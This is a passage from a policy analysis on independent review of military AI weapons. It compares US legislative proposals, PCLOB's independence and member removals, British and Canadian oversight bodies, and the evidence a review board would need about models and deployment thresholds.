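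Kelly defines "ultimate human responsibility" as the ability to understand a weapon's context, supervise or stop its use of force, and comply with the law. But the duties to allow supervision and intervention apply only "when appropriate given system design". That qualification may be unavoidable for a weapon that must keep working when an enemy jams its communications, but it also means designers could weaken the requirement by building a weapon with no link to an operator.

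Kelly is more specific on technical evidence. Each review would have to include an independent team that tries to make the weapon fail under jamming, false signals and other manipulation. Within 18 months, the test director would also have to publish standards for reliability, robustness, security and how well people and machines perform together. Public standards would let outside engineers criticise the method even when the results for a particular weapon remained secret.

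Gillibrand's proposal sets eight minimum requirements, including testing, a legal and policy review, records of known limitations and failure modes, procedures for switching the system off, and logs that investigators can use later. These requirements are close to the model documentation that a review board would need. But the department must meet the requirements only "as appropriate to the application", and the approving official would presumably decide what was appropriate. The separate certification for autonomous weapons is stricter and requires defined limits on time, area and conditions of use.

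None of the four review bills sets a maximum error rate. That is reasonable for a statute covering everything from missile defences to target-recommendation software, since an acceptable rate for one could be reckless for another. But it leaves the reviewer to decide what rate is acceptable, and a test office and an official in charge of promoting AI could reach different conclusions from the same results.

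### How long an approval would last

The HALO Act would require a new review for a variant that differed "materially" from the approved weapon. This test is as vague as the directive's, which uses "substantially", because the bill does no more than the directive to define its term.

The Coons and Reed bill adds a three-year limit on each verification. A deadline is easier to enforce than a rule that depends on what counts as a material change, but three years is a long time for AI software. The under secretary could also treat a "substantially similar variant" as already verified. The bill requires the test director to ensure that changes to a system are appropriately tested, but those tests would check for lost safety features and would not necessarily lead to a new decision on whether the weapon should be in service.

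The RAIDA Act calls for a new verification of systems that the department approved or exempted under the directive, unless one of the bill's own exceptions applies. The under secretary could temporarily waive the updated legal review in a conflict or for a "compelling national interest". The waiver could last "longer than one year", and the bill sets no maximum. The waiver does not cover the technical verification, so it is narrower than the directive's waiver.

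Kelly's bill makes certification depend on retesting after any significant software update or change in operating conditions. Gillibrand's proposal requires continuous monitoring, but its approval process for high-consequence applications sets no expiry date and does not specify which changes require a new approval.

Schiff's bill takes the toughest approach to weapons already in service. The secretary would have to review them and "immediately cease all use" of any weapon unless he could attest that it met the bill's rules on design, testing and prohibited uses. But the repair plan he would send to Congress must include any justification for the weapon's "continued use" in the meantime. These two requirements are hard to reconcile. A secretary could cite the second to keep a weapon in the field, and the bill does not assign an outside reviewer to resolve the conflict.

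### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Bills on military matters rarely pass on their own, so their sponsors usually try to get the language into the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for decades. In 2026 this worked, at least at first, for part of the review language.

The Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for its version of the defense bill in June, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. Liang writes that the AI provisions largely followed the Coons-Reed bill and included substantial portions of Kelly's. The Republican majority accepted them into the base text. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) also report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Kelly secured a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

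The committee's version would require systems to allow human supervision and intervention, provide manual control when automation fails, and keep records of how they select targets. It would also create an incident repository. Liang describes it as putting the directive's existing review into law. How closely it would do so depends on how many officials must approve a system, because the Coons-Reed bill as introduced keeps both stages of review but replaces three approving officials with one. A statute that kept the timing of the reviews but dropped joint approval would write into law a weaker review than the department has now.

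The Coons-Reed bill would give the test office a general duty to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. Kelly's bill goes further by prohibiting fielding until the director certifies the weapon.

One of the committee's prohibitions, as quoted by Bloomberg Tax, covers applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The department would largely decide what was appropriate, so the ban adds little unless the review is demanding. The same bill encourages much wider use of autonomous weapons. *Senate Bill 4784*, the version the committee reported on 15 June, includes a section establishing a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command.

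The House version of the NDAA instead orders updates to Pentagon policy on AI and autonomous weapons. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported that the committee approved this version in early June. The draft that Bryan Clark called a "big change" would extend the directive to planning and target development, which could bring decision-support software under review sooner than most of the Senate bills would. But the review would remain in a directive, and the department could revise any part that Congress had not specifically required.

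Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate's had only cleared committee. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress that month to include strong safeguards.

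Negotiators then produced a single text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which the House Armed Services Committee released on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). It has sections on deputy directors for the operational test office and on the availability of the office's annual reports. No heading in its titles on procurement and research refers to a general review of AI weapons, but the negotiators may still have kept the Senate procedure, which deals with acquisition and would more naturally appear in a later title.

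On 8 December, the compromise was still a bill that both chambers had to pass and the president had to sign. None of the review procedures in the Schiff, Gillibrand, Coons-Reed or Kelly bills was law, and neither was Beyer's target check or Slotkin's bill. Directive 3000.09 was still departmental policy. The reporting duties from earlier defence acts, the notices about waivers and the 2026 act's framework for assessing AI models were already law. According to LawAI, the 2026 act also requires an internal Pentagon committee, the AI Futures Steering Committee, in which senior officials are to develop policy on evaluating advanced AI and managing its risks.

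### Proposals for an outside body

A 2024 proposal in Just Security comes much closer to a review board than any of these bills. It calls for an AI oversight authority for national security that would follow a system throughout its life cycle and could recommend that an agency stop using it. The authority could re-examine a targeting model after fielding if retraining made it worse or troops began using it for a new purpose, without waiting for a minister to decide that the change was substantial.

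The proposal is more cautious about the authority's power, letting it recommend a stop but not order one. A recommendation can embarrass a department, particularly if the authority can publish it, but the department may still refuse. This limit would make the authority easier to defend against the charge that civilians were running military operations. It would also make access to evidence more important, since the authority would have to persuade people who could ignore it.

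British debate has focused on making existing arrangements more open. *Proceed with Caution*, the Lords committee's December 2023 report, asked the government to ensure human control over autonomous weapons, adopt an official definition of them and give Parliament a central part in decisions about their development and use. The committee also wanted the remit of the defence ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel widened to include how its principles worked in armed conflict. A wider remit would have made the panel more useful, but it would still have been an advisory body with no power to demand evidence or delay a weapon.

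The government replied in February 2024 that the report's cautious approach matched its own, and it declined to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons. That may have preserved some freedom in international negotiations, but it would also make a future statute harder to draft, because a board cannot enforce a duty to submit weapons if nobody has decided which weapons count. In November 2024 the ministry issued JSP 936, a detailed internal directive on dependable AI. The ministry can revise it without a vote in the legislature, as the US Department of Defense can with Directive 3000.09.

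General AI laws offer little basis for reviewing AI weapons. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the regulators it created cannot review them. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act provided for an AI commissioner but excluded activities under the defence minister's control. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued. A country that wanted an outside body to review AI weapons would probably need to pass a separate defence law or remove such exclusions.

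### Objections to a new body

Officials in Washington object most strongly to the delay that review could cause. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 treats bureaucracy as a military weakness, and the January memo set up a board to remove barriers. Delay is a more serious concern for AI than for most weapons, because troops may need a retrained model within days and a review board could take months to approve it.

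There is less evidence that reviews have caused such delays. The Pentagon's senior review had yet to examine a single weapon by 2019, so it is unlikely to have delayed many. A new board with a wider remit might cause more delays, especially if it had to approve every update. The proposed laws could provide better evidence. Beyer's bill would require the department to report how far its rules had prevented or delayed the use of force, although the report would cover operations, not weapons development.

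A second argument concerns responsibility. During the Anthropic dispute, Michael argued that at some level people have to trust the military to do the right thing. Commanders answer for their decisions, and in Britain ministers answer to Parliament, but board members who blocked a useful weapon would not have to fight without it. This is a strong reason to be careful with binding powers, but a much weaker one to refuse an outside body access to test results. The January memo also makes it harder to ask for that trust, since it let officials waive rules the department had presented as safeguards.

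Legislators who oppose a new body could also argue that a capable test office already exists and Congress should strengthen it. This would avoid a second organisation competing for the same few engineers with security clearances, and Kelly's bill shows how Congress could give the office real authority over fielding. But the department is seeking to cut the office's budget, so Congress would have to protect the office's money and staff as well as expand its duties.

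## Members, staff and protection from dismissal

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an outside board of experts with access to classified programmes, reviews the US government's counterterrorism work. Congress required it to have members from both parties and gave them fixed terms. In January 2025 the White House nevertheless forced out three of its four members, and by late 2026 the courts had not finally decided whether that was lawful. Members of any American review board for AI weapons would face the same risk of dismissal.

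### A small board with a large remit

Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* proposes an oversight authority modelled on PCLOB. PCLOB, which has existed in its present form since 2007, checks whether counterterrorism programmes give enough weight to privacy and civil liberties. Its remit covers military and civilian programmes but not covert operations. In principle it could examine AI that helps the military find terrorists abroad, but probably not the use of Maven against Iran's armed forces. In practice it has concentrated on intelligence programmes that affect people in the United States.

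The board has had some influence. In 2014 it recommended an end to the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' call records, and Congress ended the programme the following year. Edward Snowden's leaks had already made the programme notorious, so the board's recommendation was not the only pressure on Congress. But its members could compare the agency's claims about the programme's value with the classified record, which few other critics could do.

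By 2024 it had issued only eight public reports and four follow-up assessments. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, only one of them identified as a technologist, and its budget that year was $12.3 million. By comparison, according to Just Security, the government spent an estimated $175 billion on counterterrorism in 2018, and the Justice Department's inspector general alone had a budget of $149 million. A board for AI weapons would need far more engineers, because one technologist could not test even a small share of the Pentagon's hundreds of AI projects.

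Funding alone would not have been enough, though. PCLOB's *Congressional Budget Justifications* put its 2026 appropriation at $13.7 million, more than in 2023, although the board had only one member left.

### Terms, quorum and party balance

The president appoints PCLOB's five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. They serve six-year terms and may be reappointed. Only the chair works full-time. The board needs three members for a quorum, without which it cannot start new inquiries or finalise its recommendations, according to The Record.

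The terms end on fixed dates, so a member whom the Senate confirms late serves only the rest of the term. In an extreme case recorded in PCLOB's *Board Members*, the law professor Aditya Bamzai joined in July 2019 and his term ended six months later. He could stay until January 2021 only because the statute let members remain for a while after their terms expired. Fixed dates make it harder for one president to fill every seat at once, but they work well only if the Senate confirms members promptly.

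The Senate has often had no nominees to confirm. The dates in the biographies show that the board had no members between January 2008 and August 2012. It then lacked a quorum for about 21 months from January 2017 and seven months from July 2021. The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) describes how the board was down to a single part-time member at one point that year. Presidents could cause these gaps by leaving seats empty, without dismissing anyone.

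If a board must approve weapons, its statute would have to specify what happens during such a gap. If no weapon could enter service without a quorum, the government would have a strong reason to fill the seats, but a vacancy could also delay equipment that troops urgently needed. If weapons entered service automatically, a government that disliked review could stop appointing members. Letting the remaining members grant a short emergency approval, which would expire unless a full board confirmed it, would reduce both risks.

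The limit on party membership caps the majority's seats but does not guarantee the minority any, so a board with one Republican and four vacancies complies with it.

Just Security blames part-time service for some of PCLOB's turnover and slow reporting. By 2024 only one member had served a full six years, and most had stayed for about three. The proposal therefore calls for every member of an AI oversight authority to work full-time. That would probably speed up the work but could put off scientists who don't want to give up a university post. Edward Felten, the only non-lawyer among the 13 people who have sat on PCLOB since 2012, served while he was a professor of computer science at Princeton.

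The lack of technical members is unsurprising, since the statute calls for expertise in civil liberties and privacy. A statute for AI weapons would need to reserve seats for people who have built or tested machine-learning systems. It could make the chair and most members full-time and keep one or two part-time seats for academics.

### Pay and outside jobs

The staff would do most of the testing, and government pay makes good engineers hard to hire. PCLOB's statute caps staff pay at level V of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior federal officials, according to PolicyRisk's summary. The cap was about $183,000 in 2025, and leading AI companies pay experienced engineers several times as much. Just Security recommends the special salary rates and other flexibilities that the Department of Homeland Security planned to use for a 50-person "AI Corps". Higher pay would reduce the difference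 but not eliminate it, so a board would also have to rely on people who want the work for its own sake, perhaps for two or three years at a time.

Short stays make conflicts of interest more likely. Many people who understand targeting software learned about it in the armed forces or at a supplier such as Palantir, and may hope to go back. Part-time members can also have outside interests while they serve. Travis LeBlanc, for example, was a partner at the law firm Cooley while he sat on PCLOB. An engineer who owned shares in a company whose model the board was reviewing would have a much more direct conflict.

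American criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. It also permanently bars them from later representing a company before the government on a specific matter they handled. But it generally would not stop a reviewer from approving a supplier's model and then taking a technical job at that supplier. A statute could bar reviewers, for a year or two, from working for companies whose systems they had reviewed. A ban on working for any defence or AI company would be simpler to enforce, but few machine-learning engineers would accept it.

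### The removals of January 2025

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, a White House personnel official emailed PCLOB's three Democratic members, giving them two days to resign or face dismissal. The term of the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, was about to end anyway. LeBlanc and Felten, whom Trump had nominated in his first term, refused to resign and lost their posts. The fifth seat was already vacant, so the only remaining member was Beth Williams, a Republican whom the White House had not asked to leave.

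LeBlanc and Felten sued in February. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, they alleged that the dismissals had the "sole purpose and sole result" of denying the board a quorum. The purpose is hard to prove, but the board did lose its quorum.

The board kept publishing under a policy it had adopted in October 2024, when it still had a quorum, that lets staff issue reports without one. In April 2026 the staff reported on Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant and search the results for information about Americans. The report praised the programme and warned that too few searches for Americans' information could mean missed threats. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that Kia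 Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union dismissed it as the work of a single member who puts the administration first. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) calls the report comprehensive and its case for renewing the law strong.

The staff may well have been right about the searches. The FBI ran more than 57,000 in 2023 and only 7,413 in 2025, so it was reasonable to ask whether agents had become too cautious. But when the board split three to two over the same programme in 2023, both sides published their reasons. In 2026 the board had no second member who could disagree, so readers could not learn how a sceptic with the same access would have judged the evidence.

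### Trump v. Slaughter

LeBlanc and Felten won at first, when Judge Reggie Walton ordered their reinstatement in May 2025. Walton's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes PCLOB as an "independent, nonpartisan board of experts". He held that its statute, which did not mention removal, still implied protection from dismissal without cause.

Six weeks later the D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended his order. The court noted in *LeBlanc* (2025) that the statute contained no limit on removal. Courts had occasionally read such a limit into a law, but only for bodies that decide cases like a court, whereas PCLOB only analyses and advises.

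The two men replied that Congress had made its intention clear in 2007, when it introduced fixed, staggered terms and deleted a line under which members served at the president's "pleasure" (MLex, *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control*, 2025). That is good evidence of what Congress wanted. But the Supreme Court requires "very clear and explicit language" before it will limit the president's power of removal, and Congress could easily have included it.

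A future Congress could correct that omission, but the correction may no longer work. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will, even though a statute required cause. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had supported such protections. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, so the president must be free to remove any officer who uses part of it. The Court considers the FTC's work of making binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies to be executive power.

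On the same day, the Court upheld protection for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new weapons board would lack. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reports that the justices declined the next day to hear an appeal by a dismissed member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints. The refusal set no precedent but left her dismissal in place.

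The PCLOB appeal was put on hold in October 2025 to await *Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). It was still undecided on 13 November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the judges to side with the board. Even a victory would come too late to restore the old board, because Felten could have stayed only until January 2026. LeBlanc's term runs to January 2028, but LeBlanc and Williams would make only two members, one short of a quorum.

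### What could still protect an American board

*Slaughter* did not fully define executive power. The Court's clearest example was an agency that carries out a law "against private parties". A board that only examined weapons and reported its findings would not do this, so Congress could argue that it may still protect the board's members from dismissal. That argument would be much harder to make for a board whose approval the armed forces needed before fielding a weapon. Congress may therefore have to choose between giving a board strong powers and protecting its members from dismissal.

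Even members of an advisory board could not count on courts to protect them from dismissal. The D.C. Circuit treated PCLOB's members as senior executive officers although they only advise, and *Slaughter* overruled what remained of the 1935 precedent. Listing the grounds for removal in a statute still makes sense, in case courts uphold them, but drafters should write the rest of the statute assuming that the president can dismiss every member.

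The Congressional Research Service suggests other ways to limit a president's influence over a commission, including Senate confirmation, quorum rules and supermajority votes. These rules make it harder for a president's appointees to act alone, which is useful when a regulator might misuse its powers. They protect a watchdog much less, because a hostile president may want to stop it from acting at all. Under PCLOB's quorum rule, three departures were enough to end its formal inquiries.

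Career staff can provide some continuity when a board loses its members. In July 2026 the president removed every member of the Election Assistance Commission, the bipartisan body that helps states run elections (Blacksberg, 2026, *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?*). Its staff could continue day-to-day work, but DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms* that the vacancies could affect decisions on voting technology and standards. A weapons statute could assign more of the essential work to a chief engineer, who would receive systems, run tests and send the results to Congress even if the board lacked a quorum.

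The chief engineer might not be protected from dismissal either. *Slaughter* left open whether a president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officers appointed by the head of an agency, and it may weaken job protection for ordinary civil servants. Law360's *Full Fed. Circ. To Hear Immigration Judges' Firing Challenge* reports that the full Federal Circuit agreed in June 2026 to hear a case about two dismissed immigration judges, and its decision may help settle the point.

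Congress could also require the president to explain a dismissal in advance. The law already requires the president to give 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. In January 2025 the president dismissed more than a dozen of them without notice. A federal judge found that this broke the law but did not reinstate them. A notice rule may not prevent a dismissal, but it at least makes the dismissal a public issue.

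Placing the board in Congress, alongside the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, might best protect its members from dismissal. The head of the GAO serves a 15-year term and cannot be removed by the president. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the law, so a board in Congress could investigate and report but could not approve weapons. Unlike PCLOB, it would also have to request the Pentagon's secrets from outside the executive branch.

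### Who can withdraw a clearance

Withdrawing a member's security clearance could have almost the same effect as dismissal, because the member could no longer read classified files. PCLOB's statute requires agencies to help its members and staff get clearances quickly, but under the government's existing procedures, so the executive still decides who is cleared. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court treated that decision as largely a matter for the executive, and judges have been reluctant to second-guess it since.

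In March 2025 President Trump openly withdrew the security clearances of a list of people that included several political opponents. A statute could require an agency other than the Defense Department to handle board members' clearances and to give written reasons to a cleared committee before withdrawing one. The statute could also let the member keep the clearance during an appeal unless there was evidence of an immediate security risk. American courts might object to that last rule, but the others would still make it harder to remove a critic on the pretext of security.

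### Britain's Technology Advisory Panel

Britain protects its technical advisers on surveillance indirectly, by protecting the person who appoints them. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 created the office of Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees the use of surveillance powers, and required the commissioner to set up a Technology Advisory Panel. The commissioner appoints the panel, so the agencies under review do not choose its members. Commissioners serve three-year terms, and the government can remove one only if both Houses of Parliament agree, except in cases such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence. The panel's members have no comparable protection of their own.

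All five current members have technical backgrounds. According to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel*, the chair is the computer scientist Muffy Calder. Alison Etheridge is a professor of probability at Oxford, and Richard Mortier is a professor of computing at Cambridge. John Davies and Duncan Attwell are engineers who have worked for both government agencies and industry. The members hold security clearances, so they can discuss secret techniques with the agencies that use them.

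The panel advises the commissioner and the other judges in the office on how new technology affects surveillance powers and how to use those powers with less intrusion into privacy. Ministers can also ask for its advice. It cannot bind the judges, who must decide for themselves whether surveillance is legally justified. This division of work is sensible because whether an intrusion is worth its benefits is not a purely technical question. Its weakness is that a judge who misunderstands or ignores the advice can still make the final decision.

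The panel has produced an aid for assessing whether using an AI model is proportionate, meaning that its likely benefit justifies the intrusion. Calder also worked with the researchers Ardi Janjeva and Marion Oswald on a 2023 framework for the Alan Turing Institute. The framework considers the data a tool uses, the results it produces, how much people inspect those results, the tool's design, how the agency manages the data, and the time and resources involved. If a model searches a million messages and shows an analyst only ten, fewer people's messages reach a human reader than in a manual search, but the model has still processed everyone's, and a mistake could put an innocent person's message among the ten.

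A weapons board could use the same method but would need to ask different questions. Privacy matters less when an error could mean a strike on the wrong building. Reviewers would want to compare the software's military value with the likely harm to civilians, and to know whether a simpler tool could do the job with fewer mistakes.

### The defence ministry's ethics panel

The Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel has no statutory basis. The ministry set it up and can change its members or stop convening it. In 2022 one of the ministry's most senior civil servants chaired the panel, and its members included academics, the campaigner Richard Moyes, and employees of Palantir and the arms manufacturer BAE Systems.

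The panel's membership was fairly broad, and people from industry can explain what the technology can do. But a panel advising on military AI needs an independent chair and published minutes if some of its members work for companies that sell it. This panel had neither when the Lords committee examined it.

| | PCLOB | Technology Advisory Panel | Defence AI ethics panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute | Statute | Ministry decision |
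| Who chooses members | President, with the Senate's consent | Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Ministry of Defence |
| Technical expertise | One computer scientist among 13 members since 2012 | All five members | Mixed with law, ethics and industry |
| Protection for members | Fixed terms, which did not prevent dismissal in 2025 | Indirect, through the commissioner | None in statute |

### When reviewers come to share the agencies' outlook

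Even people who are safe from dismissal may gradually adopt the outlook of the organisations they review. Security clearances take time to obtain, so a new board will be tempted to hire people who already have them, mostly from the armed forces, intelligence agencies and contractors. Once on the board, they depend on the same organisations for information and perhaps for their next job. Just Security warns that civil liberties offices inside agencies are often captured or sidelined in this way.

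Members of outside bodies can also become too close to the agencies they oversee. PCLOB's critics called its report on surveillance abroad weak. They also objected when the board did not seek to declassify its report on XKeyscore, a tool that the National Security Agency uses to search intercepted data. This doesn't prove that members had become too close to the agencies. They may simply have found the secrecy justified, but the public had no way to check.

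Excluding former insiders would be a mistake. Attwell used to assess the security of some of the British government's most sensitive computer systems, and somebody with that experience is more likely to notice when an agency has left something out. The Technology Advisory Panel has three professors to balance its two former agency engineers. The authority proposed in Just Security could set up a committee of outside technical experts. Such a committee would be useful for checking test methods, but members without clearances could not see how a particular weapon had performed.

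The Pentagon has used academics with security clearances through JASON, a group of scientists that has carried out classified studies since 1960 and chooses its own members. Most members keep their university jobs, so their careers do not depend on the military, but the group itself depended on military money. In 2019 the Pentagon declined to renew JASON's contract, and the group survived because the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons funded it instead. A board that used a similar group would need to pay for it from its own budget.

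Open disagreement is another safeguard. A PCLOB member who had seen the classified evidence publicly criticised the board's handling of the XKeyscore report. A statute could give every member the right to attach a separate opinion to a report, with only classified details removed. One sceptic could then alert legislators to a problem even if the rest of the board had stopped looking for it.

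## Access to model documentation and deployment settings

A board needs an AI weapon's model documentation and deployment parameters to judge it before it enters service. Often no single organisation has both, because the company knows how it built the model and the armed forces know how they intend to use it. Canada and the Netherlands give their intelligence overseers strong legal rights to secret material, and the Canadian overseer has written openly about the resistance it meets.

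### What belongs in a review file

| Item | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| Source and labelling of training data | A model can fail on things its training images did not include, and it learns the labellers' mistakes |
| Model version | Last month's test results may not apply to this month's model |
| Test results by terrain, weather and target type | A good average can hide a very poor result in one setting |
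| Known failures | Commanders can avoid conditions in which the software is unreliable |
| Confidence threshold | A lower threshold finds more targets but raises more false alarms |
| Permitted targets | A model that recognises tanks well may be poor at telling military trucks from civilian ones |
| Limits on area and time | A longer or wider search brings the system into contact with more civilian objects |
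| What the operator sees | People can reject a bad proposal only if the screen shows them a reason to doubt it |
| Update history | It helps to trace when a fault appeared and whether anyone retested the model after each change |

The source of the training data is easy to overlook. Toh and Ayoub recount a 2021 US Air Force test in which target-recognition software detected missile threats correctly only 25 percent of the time. The test footage showed the threats from a different angle than the training footage. Defense One reported at the time that the software's own estimate of its success rate was about 90 percent. A reviewer who knew the camera angles could have predicted trouble despite the software's misleadingly high confidence scores.

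Labels matter most when the target is a person. According to press reports that Toh and Ayoub cite, the Israeli military's Lavender system scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The reported clues include changing phone numbers frequently, which civilians in a war zone may also have good reason to do. A reviewer of such a system would need to know whom its developers had labelled as militants in the training data. If they used the label loosely, the model could reproduce it accurately and still pick out the wrong people.

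Test results should include the earlier rounds as well as the final one. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that developers who keep adjusting a model to suit one test area can make it worse elsewhere. A final report from that area would show only the improvement.

The file should include the operator's screen, because a person's approval is worth little if they cannot check what they are approving. Palantir's *Submission to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee* (2023) argued that users must be able to "meaningfully interrogate the underlying data". A reviewer could test this by sitting at the actual screen. If it shows only a box around a vehicle and a score of 92 percent, the operator has little to check. It would be much more useful to show the source image, the time it was taken and any nearby sites on the no-strike list.

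### The same model under different limits

A board cannot approve a model without its deployment parameters, because the share of alerts that are wrong depends on where the model is used. Suppose a model finds 90 percent of missile launchers and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other vehicles. In a desert area with 20 launchers and 100 other vehicles, it would find 18 launchers on average and raise a false alarm in about one search in ten. In an urban area with 20 launchers and 50,000 other vehicles, it would still find 18 launchers on average but would also flag about 50 other vehicles. Nearly three-quarters of its alerts would then be wrong, although its error rates had not changed.

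The force could raise the confidence threshold. Suppose this cut false alarms to one in 10,000 vehicles but also meant the model found only 60 percent of the launchers.

| Setting | Launchers found, out of 20 | Other vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Desert, lower threshold | 18 | 0.1 |
| City, lower threshold | 18 | 50 |
| City, higher threshold | 12 | 5 |

Whether five false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. If analysts have time to check each one against other intelligence, they may catch all five, but a loitering munition that attacked everything the model flagged could destroy five buses or delivery vans. A board could reasonably approve the model for autonomous use in the desert and only as an aid to analysts in the city. It would also want separate tests in the city, where rubble, shadows and parked vehicles would probably change the error rates themselves.

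In its submission, Palantir reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons. It doubted that anyone could build one for general use, but thought one designed to attack tanks in certain weather and terrain might be possible. It added that even that weapon might prove unfit for service after years of development.

The submission also pointed out that the scale of the threats in a major war creates an incentive to tune systems to miss fewer threats, even if they raise more false alarms. A reviewer therefore needs to know who can change the threshold at which a system flags a threat. If an operator can lower it from a menu, the system in use can behave very differently from the one the board approved, without any change to the software. The approval should set a permitted range for the threshold, and the system should record every change.

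### Legal ways to obtain evidence

Most overseers begin by requesting documents. This requires few resources, but the reviewer has to know what to ask for, and officials decide which papers answer the request. If a reviewer asks for "test reports", officials might not include an engineer's email about a test that the team abandoned.

A duty to hand over certain records without a request helps the reviewer learn of things it would not know to ask about. Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), must by law tell its overseer about some kinds of operation. A weapons statute could require the ministry to send the board records of every new model version, failed test and change of threshold. A small staff could receive far more than it could read, so standard forms and a short list of events that require immediate notice would help.

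Reviewers with direct log-in access can search live systems themselves, so officials do not choose which files they find. They can also compare a polished summary with the original records. Read-only access would keep them from altering anything by accident. But they would need training on each system, and they would still miss anything that nobody had recorded.

Interviews can fill some of those gaps. A reviewer could ask an engineer why the team lowered a threshold or who decided to leave out the winter tests. Taking evidence under oath makes lying riskier, but it does little to protect an employee who fears being fired for telling the truth.

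None of these powers necessarily extends to private companies. A subpoena, a legally enforceable order to produce documents or give evidence, can. PCLOB, the US privacy board, cannot subpoena a company directly and must ask the attorney general to do so. An attorney general who refuses must explain the decision to the board and notify Congress. This arrangement would be weak for a weapons board, because the attorney general, a member of the president's cabinet, could block an inquiry into a weapon the president wanted. There is a precedent for a stronger power, since the Pentagon's inspector general can issue subpoenas directly.

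### Canada's review agency

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) reviews national security and intelligence work across the federal government, including the defence department and the armed forces. In a report on how the military gathers intelligence from the internet, NSIRA found that the military had the legal authority to collect publicly available information but did too little to protect privacy (Bronskill, *Spy watchdog flags privacy risk from military's online intelligence activities*, 2026).

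The *National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Act* (2019) gives NSIRA timely access to any information in the "possession or under the control" of a government department. Officials must also provide any explanations the agency considers necessary. NSIRA decides what is relevant to a review, so a department cannot withhold a model's error logs by declaring them irrelevant.

NSIRA's right of access does not extend to Cabinet confidences, which include records of ministers' private deliberations. A weapons board with the same limit could read a test report but might never learn why ministers accepted the risk it described. NSIRA's remit also depends on a link to national security or intelligence. Software that searches intelligence for targets clearly has that link, but the recognition model inside a missile may not. A weapons statute could avoid this uncertainty by listing the systems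 it covers.

In October 2025, NSIRA began to use its powers on AI by opening a review of how security agencies define, use and govern the technology. In its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025), NSIRA told the defence minister and others to expect requests for system access and possibly inspections of technical systems. The review will provide a baseline for later work, so it is broader and probably shallower than an examination of one weapon.

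A closer model for a weapons board is NSIRA's "technical assurance review", a short examination of a single system, application or process. NSIRA made these reviews permanent after a pilot in 2025. The first letter under the permanent programme, *Technical Assurance Review (TAR) of a Specific CSE Activity* (2026), requires "direct or directed access to technical systems". Directed access presumably means that an agency employee operates the system on a reviewer's instructions. This protects a fragile or highly secret system, but it also lets the agency see what the reviewer is looking for.

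### Canadian disputes over access

NSIRA's legal rights of access have not guaranteed cooperation. Its *Expectations for Responsiveness in Reviews* asks departments for access up to "full independent direct access to systems", and warns that NSIRA intends to report publicly on how well each one cooperates. NSIRA's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) noted that several departments had become quicker and more thorough, but it called inconsistent disclosure "routine" and reported "institutional resistance" to NSIRA's access rights. Outdated computer systems also hindered disclosure at times. NSIRA's complaints to ministers had mixed results.

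The pandemic, more than any resistance, kept NSIRA from carrying out all the independent checks it had planned under its "trust but verify" approach. NSIRA relied instead on documents and meetings with experts. This was a reasonable substitute at the time, but it left the reviewers dependent on material and explanations from the departments they were checking.

The best-documented dispute concerned the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the federal police force. Osama El-Bahnasawy had complained about how the force handled an investigation of his son, who pleaded guilty in the United States to terrorism charges. In January 2022 NSIRA asked the police for the legal advice they had received in the case, and in April they refused. NSIRA issued a summons in February 2024, and the attorney general challenged it. In *Attorney General of Canada v. Osama El-Bahnasawy* (2025), the Federal Court upheld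 the summons, almost three and a half years after NSIRA's request.

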